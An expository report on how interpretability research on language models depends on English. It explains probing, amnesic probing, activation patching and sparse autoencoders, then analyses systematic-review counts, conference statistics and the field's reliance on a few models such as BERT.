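# English-centric bias in interpretability research on language models

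## Interpretability methods and the ways a study can depend on English

Interpretability research studies what a language model represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Much of it concerns grammar, such as whether a model trained only to predict words distinguishes nouns from verbs or tracks which noun a verb agrees with. Researchers have mostly tested this on English sentences, but have often presented the results as facts about language models in general. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of 337 articles, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found that 69% tested only English. A systematic review states its rules for finding, selecting and coding studies so that others can check its counts.

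How much this matters depends on the method a study uses, and on which part of the study is English.

### Transformers and their activations

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a design from 2017 that also underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer k computes

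hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the output of the attention part and mₖ the output of the MLP. The vectors h are the model's activations at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this running sum is a large part of why transformers suit internal analysis: a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components.

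Models in the BERT family, which includes BERT (2018), RoBERTa and multilingual BERT (mBERT), predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Causal models, such as GPT-2, predict each token only from the tokens before it. Either kind can be monolingual, trained on text in one language, or multilingual, trained on text in many languages together.

### Behavioural tests

The simplest way to study a model is to leave the inside alone. A behavioural test uses only the model's outputs or output probabilities. For grammar the usual material is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. This pair comes from BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark (the asterisk marks the ungrammatical sentence):

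- Many girls insulted themselves.
- \*Many girls insulted herself.

The researcher checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version of a sentence than to the ungrammatical one, repeats this over many pairs, and reports how often it does. Random guessing would score 50%.

Such tests take little compute and are easy to compare across models, but they don't show how the model chose the pronoun. It might represent the subject as plural and match the pronoun to it, or it might only have learned that "girls" and "themselves" often occur near each other.

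### Probing: a worked example

Probing goes one step inside. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, on a model's activations to see whether some property can be read from them. Take part of speech. Run a few thousand sentences through the model and save the activation h of every word at layer k. Human annotators have already tagged each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. Then, without changing the model at all, train a linear classifier to predict the tag y from the activation:

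p(y|h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. Wh + b gives one score per tag, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the accuracy on new sentences, and repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using 45 English part-of-speech tags and ELMo. ELMo is a recurrent network, not a transformer, but the procedure is the same. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. These scores look like strong evidence that the model encodes parts of speech, with the first layer marginally ahead.

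But a probe can also learn the task itself. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model has learned nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang addressed this with a control task. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

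| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, gained a tenth of a point on the real task but was also very good at memorising. Even in English, the answer to which layer encodes parts of speech best depends on the measure, because the second layer has slightly lower accuracy but clearly higher selectivity.

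Even a good control doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the probe being trained separately from the model. The probe's score therefore doesn't measure what the model does with its activations, which can contain information that no later layer uses.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, again with English text. Their idea was to delete the information and see whether word prediction suffered. If w is the direction a linear probe relies on, then

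h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same activation with that direction removed. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and carried on until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. As a check, they removed an equal number of random directions.

Coarse part of speech was readable with 92.3% accuracy, and deleting it cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after the random deletion. The model evidently relies on something in those directions. The start of a phrase was also readable, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 59.3% for guessing, but deleting it didn't reduce prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, the deletion lowered accuracy by less than one point. They suggest that earlier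 layers may already have finished using phrase boundaries, so the result applies to the last layer and doesn't show that the whole network ignores them.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the deletion method with two newer methods and found both more precise. With the original method, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones in two of three cases, whereas the check requires targeted deletions to do more harm.

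### Mechanistic studies

Amnesic probing is an intervention because the researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes. Another common intervention is activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The dogs", saves one component's activation, and substitutes it for the matching activation while the model processes "The dog". If "bark" then becomes more probable than "barks", that component carries information about grammatical number that the model uses.

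This report counts a study as mechanistic if it examines internal components such as layers, neurons, attention heads or circuits, with or without interventions. Graichen and colleagues likewise include purely observational work, but Barez and colleagues require a causal test and exclude probing on its own.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task. Researchers find one by testing which components and connections they can disable without losing the behaviour. Graichen and colleagues describe work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who identified a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B model. When they shifted the relevant activations for Spanish inputs towards those for English ones, the predicted number of the Spanish verb flipped. This result is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than high scores from two probes.

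Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a neuron that fires both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. It approximates h as Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z, which is mostly zeros, records how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises

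‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so that the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active. The result is thousands of features without names. To name them, an automated pipeline typically collects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and infers what they have in common.

### Four things "English-centric" can mean

The **test material** is the set of sentences a researcher feeds to the model. A study is English-only when all of these sentences are in English, whatever languages the model learned from. The part-of-speech and phrase-boundary experiments above are both English-only. Readers can't always tell from a paper whether its test material is English. The linguist Emily Bender, in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, notes that people usually call the English Penn Treebank, a standard source of tagged sentences,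 just "the Penn Treebank", although there are Penn treebanks for Chinese and Arabic too.

A study can depend on English through the model's training data, which may be mostly or entirely English. Adding languages to the test set doesn't change what the model learned from, and the languages of the test material can differ from those of the training data. If a researcher probes mBERT, a multilingual model, with English sentences, the study is still English-only. Conversely, the 2026 survey of language abilities reports work that used multilingual test material and found directions for grammatical concepts shared across languages in models trained mainly on English.

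A study can also depend on English through its tools or their labels. A tag set may suit English grammar better than other grammars, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have learned its features from mostly English activations. If the texts used to label a feature were all English, a feature labeled "plural noun" might respond only to English plural nouns, and nobody would notice until someone ran the tool on another language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines this last possibility by checking whether labels for Gemma Scope 2, an openly available set of SAEs, hold across languages, scripts and rewordings.

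A multilingual model might convert other languages into something English-like in its middle layers, then convert back before answering. The survey treats this as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled account. Unlike the language of the tests, the training text or the tools, this would be a fact about how the model computes. An English-only study couldn't detect the conversion because its input would already be in English.

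### Why English is a poor stand-in for other languages

*Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022) describes English as similar to a handful of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, often because of shared history, and very different from most of the rest. For studies of grammar, it matters particularly that English has fairly rigid word order and that its words change form very little. Only its pronouns still show case, the marking of a word's role in the sentence, as in "he" and "him".

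Compare these two Russian sentences:

- Собака укусила мальчика. (*Sobaka ukusila mal'chika.*)
- Мальчика укусила собака. (*Mal'chika ukusila sobaka.*)

Both mean "The dog bit the boy", with a difference in emphasis. Reversing the nouns doesn't change who bit whom, because the word endings show it. *Mal'chika* is the form used when the boy is bitten (if he did the biting, it would be *mal'chik*), and the verb ends in *-a* to agree with the feminine noun *sobaka*. In English, swapping the nouns would change the meaning to "The boy bit the dog".

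A probe may find "the subject" in English activations with high accuracy, but in most English sentences the subject is also the noun before the verb, so the probe could be detecting either. Constructions such as "the boy that the dog bit" separate the two, but a random sample of English text won't contain many. The second Russian sentence does separate them. Similarly, an attention head that appears to link verbs to their subjects could be linking them to the nearest noun on the left. These findings may well carry over to other languages, but English data give little reason to be confident that they will.

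Behavioural tests are limited in a different way, because they can only test agreement that the language marks. The English verb "bit" has the same form with every subject, so it cannot provide a minimal pair for agreement. Its Russian equivalent can, because *sobaka ukusila* ("the dog bit") is grammatical and *sobaka ukusil*, with the masculine verb form, is not. A model could therefore do well on every English agreement test without being tested on gender agreement in verbs.

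Rich word forms also affect the controls. Hewitt and Liang observe that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that appeared in its training data. In a language where nouns and verbs have many forms, more of the test words will be new for the same amount of training text. Control accuracy should then fall, and selectivity may rise for reasons unrelated to the model, so comparing a selectivity of 26 in English with the same figure in Russian would be risky. Researchers can at least build the control from the language they're studying, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) did by assigning random tags to the words in MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset.

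A study can also depend on how English is written. English puts spaces between words, while Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't, so researchers have to decide what counts as a word in those languages before they can tag or probe it. Hebrew and Arabic are traditionally written with only the consonants. Script can matter even within one language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* cites a 2026 finding that text in a language with a non-Latin script activates a largely different set of SAE features when it is written in Latin letters.

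## How much of the research tests only English

Two systematic reviews have counted the languages tested in interpretability research, and both found that about two-thirds of studies tested only English. One covers research on syntax and is the source of the 69% figure. The other covers linguistic knowledge more broadly. But much interpretability research isn't about linguistic knowledge, and for that work the counts are older and cover fewer studies, or there is only a general impression.

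### A review of syntax research

Graichen and colleagues wanted to find out what transformers learn about syntax from predicting words. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "syntactic knowledge" combined with "LLMs" or "transformer". They also followed citations to and from six earlier reviews of the topic, a technique called snowballing. They found 263 articles in the reviews' reference lists, then added some of the works those articles cited and most of the later articles that cited the reviews. If a review had been cited more than 100 times, they checked only the 30–40% of citing articles that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant.

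The search, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025, produced 636 candidates. The review excluded studies that were mainly about other architectures or machine translation models, studies that didn't test syntax, and papers without experiments, such as surveys. It also excluded theses and blog posts but allowed preprints. The final database holds 337 articles and more than 3,000 individual results.

For each article, they recorded by hand which languages the test material was in, whether English was among them, and whether it was the only one. They used AI tools (Google's NotebookLM and ChatGPT) to help extract some other details, such as the name of the method.

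English was the only language tested in 69% of the articles (roughly 233) and one of the languages tested in 91%. By subtraction, about 22% (roughly 74) tested English together with at least one other language, and about 9% (roughly 30) tested no English. The 69% matters more than the 91% because studies that test only English can't show whether a result depends on it. Including English isn't a problem in itself, since a study that compares Finnish with English is more informative than one that tests either alone.

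Two-thirds of the studies used only monolingual models, and the vast majority of those models were trained on English. The database contains very few studies of typology, or how grammars differ from one language to another.

Mechanistic studies seem to be at least as concentrated on English. The database has 140 of them, and in 79% the researchers reported clear evidence that the model has syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues say the "vast majority" of this evidence comes from English-only studies, but they show the split in a chart without stating a percentage. An exact percentage would be most useful for this part of the literature, because mechanistic studies can show what a model actually uses.

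### A review of linguistic knowledge inside models

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) covers semantics, morphology and discourse as well as syntax, but its criteria are stricter in other respects. It includes only studies that looked inside a model, which rules out purely behavioural tests, and only those that used base models, meaning models without further training for a particular task or to work as a chatbot.

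Their Google Scholar search returned about 5,580 articles published between 2018 and October 2024, many more than they could read. They cut the list down as follows:

- They dropped every article with fewer than three citations.
- They set the preprints aside and, for each year, kept the 100 remaining articles that Google Scholar ranked highest (85 for the ten months of 2024). That gave them 685 articles.
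- They searched for the 1,040 preprints in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. From those they found there, they kept the ones that ranked in the top 100 for their year, which added 191 articles.

Six annotators then screened the resulting 876 articles, mostly by title and abstract, with two people judging each one. This left 277, and a full reading reduced them to 160. Of these, 103 studied only English, 42 studied English alongside other languages, and 15 didn't include English.

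| | Syntax review | Linguistic knowledge review |
|---|---|---|
| Methods included | Behavioural, probing and mechanistic | Only those that look inside the model |
| Cut-off | July 2025 | October 2024 |
| Studies | 337 | 160 |
| English only | 69% | 64% |
| English and other languages | 22% | 26% |
| No English | 9% | 9% |

This comparison could be unfair because Graichen and colleagues counted the languages of the test material, while López-Otal and colleagues refer to the languages of the models. If López-Otal and colleagues counted every language a model was trained on, they would have classed any study of mBERT as multilingual, even if all its test sentences were in English.

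The review's figures suggest that it counted the languages researchers analysed in each model, not every language in the model's training text. mBERT was trained on about 100 languages, including German, and appears in 38 of the review's studies, but German appears in only 21. This is close to what the other review counted.

### Which other languages appear

López-Otal and colleagues also give a count for each language. After English, with 145 studies, there is a very steep drop:

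| Language | Studies |
|---|---|
| English | 145 |
| German | 21 |
| French, Russian | 20 each |
| Finnish, Turkish | 17 each |
| Chinese, Italian, Spanish | 14 each |
| Czech, Korean | 11 each |
| Basque | 10 |
| Hebrew, Polish, Swedish | 8 each |
| Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese | 7 each |
| Hindi, Indonesian, Persian, Tamil | 6 each |

Another 33 entries have five studies or fewer, and 18 of those have only one or two. The entries for "Chinese" and "Mandarin Chinese" overlap, as do those for "Filipino" and "Tagalog". Yoruba has one study. Bengali and Swahili don't appear, though they have far more speakers than most of the European languages on the list.

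The number of speakers doesn't determine the ranking. Finnish, with around five million speakers, has 17 studies, while Hindi, with several hundred million, has 6. The list is also heavily European, although it includes Turkish, Korean and Basque, whose grammars are very unlike that of English.

These counts make the coverage look broader than it is. Only 57 of the 160 studies looked at any language other than English, yet the non-English entries add up to 324, an average of nearly six for each of those 57 studies. A good part of the list must therefore come from studies that ran the same test on many languages at once, where a language like Latvian is one row in a results table. Such studies are valuable for checking whether a finding generalises, but they are less likely to examine something peculiar to Latvian.

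### Why the two reviews agree

The two reviews both arrive at about two-thirds, but they aren't independent, because the later one used the earlier one as a source. Graichen and colleagues screened all 113 studies that López-Otal and colleagues had listed under syntax, and seem to have included most of them. Judging by authors and dates, 29 of the first 35 studies in that list also appear among the 337 in the later review. If the rest of the list is similar, the reviews share about 90 studies, which would be more than half of the earlier review and over a quarter of the later one.

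However, the overlap can't account for the whole result. In the most extreme case, the larger review would include all 103 English-only studies from the smaller review and none of the smaller review's other studies. Even then, about 130 of the 234 studies that only the larger review found, or 56%, would be English-only.

The reason for the gap between 64% and 69% is less clear. The larger review includes behavioural tests, which the smaller one leaves out, and its cut-off date is nine months later. The smaller one includes semantics. Any of these differences could shift the share by a few points, so the gap isn't evidence that the field became more English-centric between the two cut-off dates.

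### Whether the searches favoured English

Both teams searched with English keywords, and López-Otal and colleagues accepted only papers written in English. Both searches would probably miss a paper in Russian about how a model handles Russian. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword search probably missed publications in other languages, but note that they also looked for studies in other ways.

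If the searches missed such papers, the English-only share is too high. About 233 of the 337 syntax articles are English-only, so the search would have to have missed about 130 relevant studies, all testing another language, for that share to fall to half. That seems unlikely for a topic as narrow as syntax in transformers. In the smaller review, 46 missing studies would be enough, so its English-only majority is less certain.

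The three-citation minimum and the reliance on Google Scholar's ranking, which takes citations into account, could also raise the English-only share if studies of other languages attract fewer citations than studies of English. This bias doesn't look large. The syntax review had no citation minimum and relied less on the ranking, but it still found a slightly higher English-only share. A strong citation effect should have produced a lower share, though the comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different subjects.

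Both reviews also leave out blog posts, but AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their best-known mechanistic work on their own websites. The reviews are therefore a better guide to academic research on grammar than to the companies' research.

Then there is the question of whether the annotators were consistent. López-Otal and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

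κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0.56 is conventionally considered "moderate" agreement. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, it would mean that the annotators agreed on 78% of the articles.

This value describes the screening step, in which annotators decided whether an article was about linguistic knowledge inside a model. It would be worrying if it described the language counts instead. A third annotator settled the disagreements, and everyone's choices then went through a full reading. Inconsistent screening makes it less clear which articles belong in the review, but it would distort the English-only share only if the borderline articles differed from the rest in the languages they tested, and there's no obvious reason why they would.

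Graichen and colleagues don't report inter-annotator agreement. They argue that a second annotator would have added little, because the coding involved copying explicit facts from each paper, such as model names. That is nearly right for languages. Some papers on English never mention the language, so the annotator has to infer it from the dataset, but anyone who works in the field will recognise the common English datasets.

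### What earlier surveys covered

Snowballing risks carrying any preference for English in earlier reviews over into the new one, because their reference lists supplied 263 of the 636 candidate articles.

There are signs of such a preference. Linzen and Baroni (2021), whose review was one of the six, introduce their evidence as work on English subject–verb agreement, filler–gap dependencies (as in "the book that she bought", where "the book" is the object of "bought") and other syntactic phenomena. But they don't name a language when they conclude that modern neural networks "can learn a surprising amount about syntax".

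These older surveys are narrative reviews, in which experts discuss the work they consider important without counting it. Graichen and colleagues summarise the limits that the six reviews identified: the models' reliance on superficial cues, their sensitivity to the choice of words, and their trouble with rare constructions and subtle distinctions. The summary lists only weaknesses of the models and doesn't mention a shortage of evidence from languages other than English, which would be a weakness of the research.

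López-Otal and colleagues justify their review partly on the grounds that some existing surveys study only English-based models, but they don't specify which ones. They make other points about the two best-known surveys, saying that Rogers and colleagues' *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) deals only partly with linguistic knowledge and that Chang and Bergen's survey relies on different methods. Graichen and colleagues cite Waldis and colleagues (2024) as an earlier source on the state of the literature, specifically on the field's concentration on BERT.

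### Interpretability papers at ACL 2021

The counts so far cover only research on linguistic knowledge, where researchers might care more than usual about differences between languages. The most precise figures for interpretability research in general come from a single year.

Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) argued in *Square One Bias in NLP* that in the standard natural language processing (NLP) experiment, researchers test a system on English data and try to maximise its accuracy. In their view, researchers who depart from this standard usually do so in one respect at a time, so those who study interpretability, for example, tend to stay with English.

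To test the idea they classified all 461 papers that researchers had presented as talks at ACL 2021, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and one of the main conferences in the field. They recorded the languages each paper used for evaluation, and whether it contributed to multilinguality, fairness, efficiency or interpretability. Some of the results by conference track were:

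| Track | Papers | English only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Analysis | 18 | 100% |
| Question Answering | 24 | 95.8% |
| Dialog and Interactive Systems | 42 | 90.5% |
| Interpretability and Analysis | 18 | 88.9% |
| Machine Learning for NLP | 42 | 66.7% |
| Syntax | 10 | 40.0% |
| Machine Translation and Multilinguality | 58 | 0% |
| All talks | 461 | 69.4% |

The figure for the interpretability track corresponds to 16 of 18 papers. The same study also examined the first ten papers available as preprints in the programme of BlackboxNLP 2021, a workshop devoted to interpretability. Nine of those tested only English. The exception, a paper on speech, compared how models represent the sounds of words across languages.

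These are very small samples. One way to express the uncertainty is a Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying shares that are reasonably compatible with a sample. For an observed share p in n papers, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 18 this gives a range from 67% to 97%, and for 9 out of 10 a range from 60% to 98%. So both samples are compatible with almost complete dominance by English, but also with the two-thirds that the systematic reviews found.

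Even these ranges somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample. The 18 papers are all the talks in one track at one conference, so the interval is meaningful only if they represent the interpretability research of that time. The ten workshop papers came from the top of a programme, and organisers often group talks by theme. Whether a paper was posted early as a preprint might also be related to its topic.

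Another limitation of Ruder and colleagues' analysis is that the published table doesn't show how many of the interpretability papers outside the interpretability track tested only English. They counted 11.7% of the 461 papers, about 54, as contributing to interpretability. Only 12 of those were in the interpretability track, which leaves about 42 in the rest of the conference.

The contrast between 88.9% and 69.4% suggests that interpretability research is more English-centric than the rest of NLP. A random draw of 18 papers from the 461 would include 16 or more English-only papers about one time in twenty, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

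The average of 69.4% is a poor benchmark, though, because it includes 58 papers on machine translation and multilinguality, none of which could reasonably have been English-only. Without that track, the average rises to about 79% and the gap shrinks from nearly 20 points to 10, or about two of the 18 interpretability papers. Interpretability research in 2021 was therefore probably about as English-centric as most of NLP. Work on dialogue, question answering and sentiment was, if anything, more English-centric.

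The contrast with the syntax track is more striking, even allowing for its size. Only 4 of its 10 papers were English-only, so at the same conference the researchers working on syntax itself used a wider range of languages than those trying to explain what models do. (All six papers in a track called Linguistic Theories tested only English, so an interest in linguistics is clearly no guarantee.)

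The same data offer some support for the claim that researchers change one thing at a time. Of the papers, 13.9% made a multilingual contribution and 11.7% made an interpretability contribution. If these were unrelated, about seven or eight papers should have made both, but fewer than 1% of the papers, or four at most, combined any two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability. These numbers are also very small. In addition, a paper counted as multilingual only if it evaluated on at least three languages, or four if it was about translation, so a study comparing English with Basque would not have qualified.

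### Research on multilingual models

The imbalance may persist even in research that sets out to study several languages. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) surveyed this research up to February 2025 in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*. They searched titles and abstracts in three large collections of papers for terms related to interpretability, language models and multilinguality. Their keywords also included the name of every language with more than a million speakers, so their search is much better than the others at finding, for instance, a study of Tamil that never uses the word "multilingual".

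The search returned 721 candidates, and two rounds of screening reduced them to 226 papers, so there is a substantial body of work on other languages for those who search for it by name. These papers cover far more than grammar, including applications such as legal and medical question answering, so the count doesn't show that the systematic reviews missed 200 studies.

The survey by Resck and colleagues selects papers on multilingual models and languages other than English, so it can't show what share of research tests only English. It does show that the selected papers cover languages very unevenly. Only 8% of them, about 18 papers, include low-resource languages, which the survey defines as those with less than 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web text. Among the papers on languages above that threshold, 30% involved Chinese, 16% German and 10% French.

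The order differs from the one in the review of linguistic knowledge, where German came first and Chinese was level with Italian and Spanish. The difference in scope probably explains much of this. The Chinese papers include a good deal of applied work that a review of grammar and meaning would exclude, such as systems that predict share prices or court judgements and explain their predictions.

Resck and colleagues also found that studies of low-resource languages often apply a ready-made tool to a practical task. In a typical example, researchers run LIME, a general-purpose method for estimating how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, on a hate speech detector for Urdu and Sindhi. Studies of how a model represents such a language internally are much rarer, and Resck and colleagues describe advanced work on African and Asian languages in particular as notably scarce. They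 present this as a judgement and give no count of studies by method.

The researchers describe their work as a survey, not a systematic review. They chose keywords to be representative rather than exhaustive, and their judgments of relevance were partly subjective, so the 8% is best taken as a rough figure. It also depends on the 0.1% threshold, and a stricter definition of "low-resource" would make it smaller.

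### Descriptions of neurons and features

Figures on English-only testing are least precise for the newest methods. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys work that uses one language model to describe what the parts of another respond to. These parts may be neurons, attention heads, SAE features or whole circuits. A typical description is a short label like "legal clauses", written by a model such as GPT-4.

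One survey states that the "vast majority" of the research it covers uses English-language models and text. It lists this as a limitation of the survey but gives no figure. Its overview table of 16 studies includes the models and datasets but has no column for language, so a reader can't easily work out the share from it.

Five of the 16 studies describe parts of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained to work in several languages. But their labels depend on the language of the passages used to produce them, so the choice of model also doesn't show whether a study tested only English.

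Feldhus and Kopf consider it largely an open question whether the methods and the concepts they uncover carry over to other languages. Their impression of the literature agrees with what Graichen and colleagues say about mechanistic studies of syntax. Both assessments come from people who had read the work closely, but "vast majority" could mean 75% or 95% in either one.

### Whether the share is changing

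López-Otal and colleagues write that the field is "steadily opening up" to other language families. They support this with the number of languages in their list, which is a total for 2018 to 2024. That total shows that researchers have studied many languages at least once, but not that they are studying them more often than before.

Graichen and colleagues found that the number of studies peaked in 2022, that probing has become much less common, and that causal models are now studied more often than bidirectional ones like BERT. They don't report the English-only share by year in either the main text or the appendix, but it would be easy to calculate from their database, which lists each article's year and whether it tested only English.

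The 2021 conference figures alone can't show whether 16 out of 18 was typical or has since improved. That would require a similar count from a later ACL, using the same rules. Comparing the 2021 figures with the 69% from the syntax review would mix a change over time with a change of subject, since the 2021 sample covers all kinds of interpretability research and the review covers only syntax.

About two-thirds of the studies in both reviews tested English alone, even though researchers have had the multilingual model mBERT since 2018. It is still reasonable to expect some improvement, because many recent causal models were trained on text in dozens of languages, so researchers can test a second language without finding a second model. None of these counts includes work published after July 2025.

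## How far the research rests on a few models, and why

More than half of the 337 articles in the syntax review used BERT. Graichen and colleagues found 54 different models in these articles, treating different sizes of the same model as one. They counted a model once for each study that used it, which gave 609 uses. BERT accounts for 30% of these, or roughly 183.

BERT and its variants account for 58% of model uses, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62%. These figures overlap heavily because GPT-2 is the only one of the four outside the BERT family. The other 50 models share the remaining 38%, averaging fewer than five uses each.

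The review of linguistic knowledge is even more lopsided. For their 160 studies, López-Otal and colleagues list:

| Model | Uses |
|---|---|
| BERT and its monolingual variants | 122 |
| RoBERTa and its monolingual variants | 39 |
| mBERT | 38 |
| GPT-2 and its monolingual variants | 13 |
| XLNet | 13 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 11 |
| Llama, BLOOM | 0 |

The 122 include versions of BERT trained on other single languages, so not all of them are the English model. The review's methods also favoured BERT somewhat. Its search terms included "transformer" and "BERT" but no other model's name, and its three-citation minimum worked against recent articles, which are more likely to use newer models. But BERT still came first by a wide margin for Graichen and colleagues, who had no citation minimum and named no model in their keywords.

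Few studies check whether a result depends on the type of model. In the syntax review, 59% of studies tested only bidirectional models, 28% tested only causal ones, and 13% (about 44) tested both.

### The shift to causal models

Causal models have overtaken bidirectional ones in syntax research partly because they are better suited to generating text, so developers built chatbots on them and made them much larger. Researchers who wanted to study a large model had little choice but to use a causal one. In the BLiMP results that Graichen and colleagues collected, every model with more than a billion parameters and more than 30 billion tokens of training text is causal.

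Methods changed at about the same time. The number of studies that probed bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, a drop that Graichen and colleagues link to Belinkov's criticism of probing. Interpretability research as a whole was still growing. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (*From Insights to Actions*, 2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at the ACL and EMNLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, the newer mechanistic methods mostly developed alongside causal transformers.

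This makes older and newer findings hard to compare, because the type of model, its size and the method all changed together. Even a simple minimal-pair test isn't quite the same. A causal model gives a sentence a probability by predicting each word from the words before it:

log p(s) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

BERT has no such left-to-right probability. Researchers usually hide one word at a time, let BERT predict it from all the others, and add up the results:

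score(s) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | all the other words)

### Models in recent mechanistic studies

Nobody seems to have published a count of the model families used in mechanistic research in general, but individual studies give some idea of which are common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of one type of intervention, used GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for studying how models change with size and training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, used Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. *Pando* (2026), which tests whether interpretability methods work on models that don't explain their decisions, used only Gemma 2.

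Three studies are too few to show how common each model family is, but they show that researchers in 2026 were working with models from 2024 or earlier. One study used GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

### How the choice of model limits the choice of language

BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia were trained almost entirely on English. If a researcher gives BERT a Finnish sentence, it splits the words into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. If BERT then failed a test of Finnish grammatical agreement, the result would show only that it hadn't learned Finnish. A researcher who chooses one of these models has, in effect, also chosen to test in English.

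Testing in English also affects which model researchers choose. A researcher whose test sentences are all in English doesn't need a multilingual model, and may reasonably prefer one trained only on English. The results then give the next researcher another reason to use the same model.

The figures from the syntax review fit this account. Of the studies it covered, 66% used only monolingual models, 20% used only multilingual ones and 14% used both. So 34% included a multilingual model, which is close to the 31% that tested a language other than English. These needn't be the same studies, since there are monolingual models for Russian, Finnish and many other languages.

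When researchers test a separate monolingual model for each language, differences in the results may not come from grammar. An English BERT and a Finnish BERT, for example, also differ in their training text and vocabulary. A multilingual model avoids this problem, but it has usually seen far more English than Finnish.

The standard designs may suit English better than some other languages. Ruder and colleagues point out that common ways of splitting words into tokens don't line up well with the meaningful parts of words, which matters most in languages whose words take many forms. Models that read individual characters often do well in such languages, but as of 2022, researchers hadn't developed attribution methods for them. These methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Interpretability researchers tend to build tools for widely used models, and those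 models became standard largely because they performed well on English.

Newer multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, loosen the link between the choice of model and the choice of language.

### Open weights, size and cost

Studying a model's activations requires access to its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. López-Otal and colleagues give this as one reason for the age of the models in their review, because OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main GPT models after GPT-2. The other reason they give is size. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with N parameters needs about 2N bytes of memory just to hold its weights:

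| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.2 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 18 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB |

An ordinary laptop can run BERT, while the largest Llama model needs several specialised processors and software to split the model among them. Saving activations or computing gradients takes more memory than just running a model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* ran its experiments on a machine with one 48 GB graphics card, and its largest model had 9 billion parameters.

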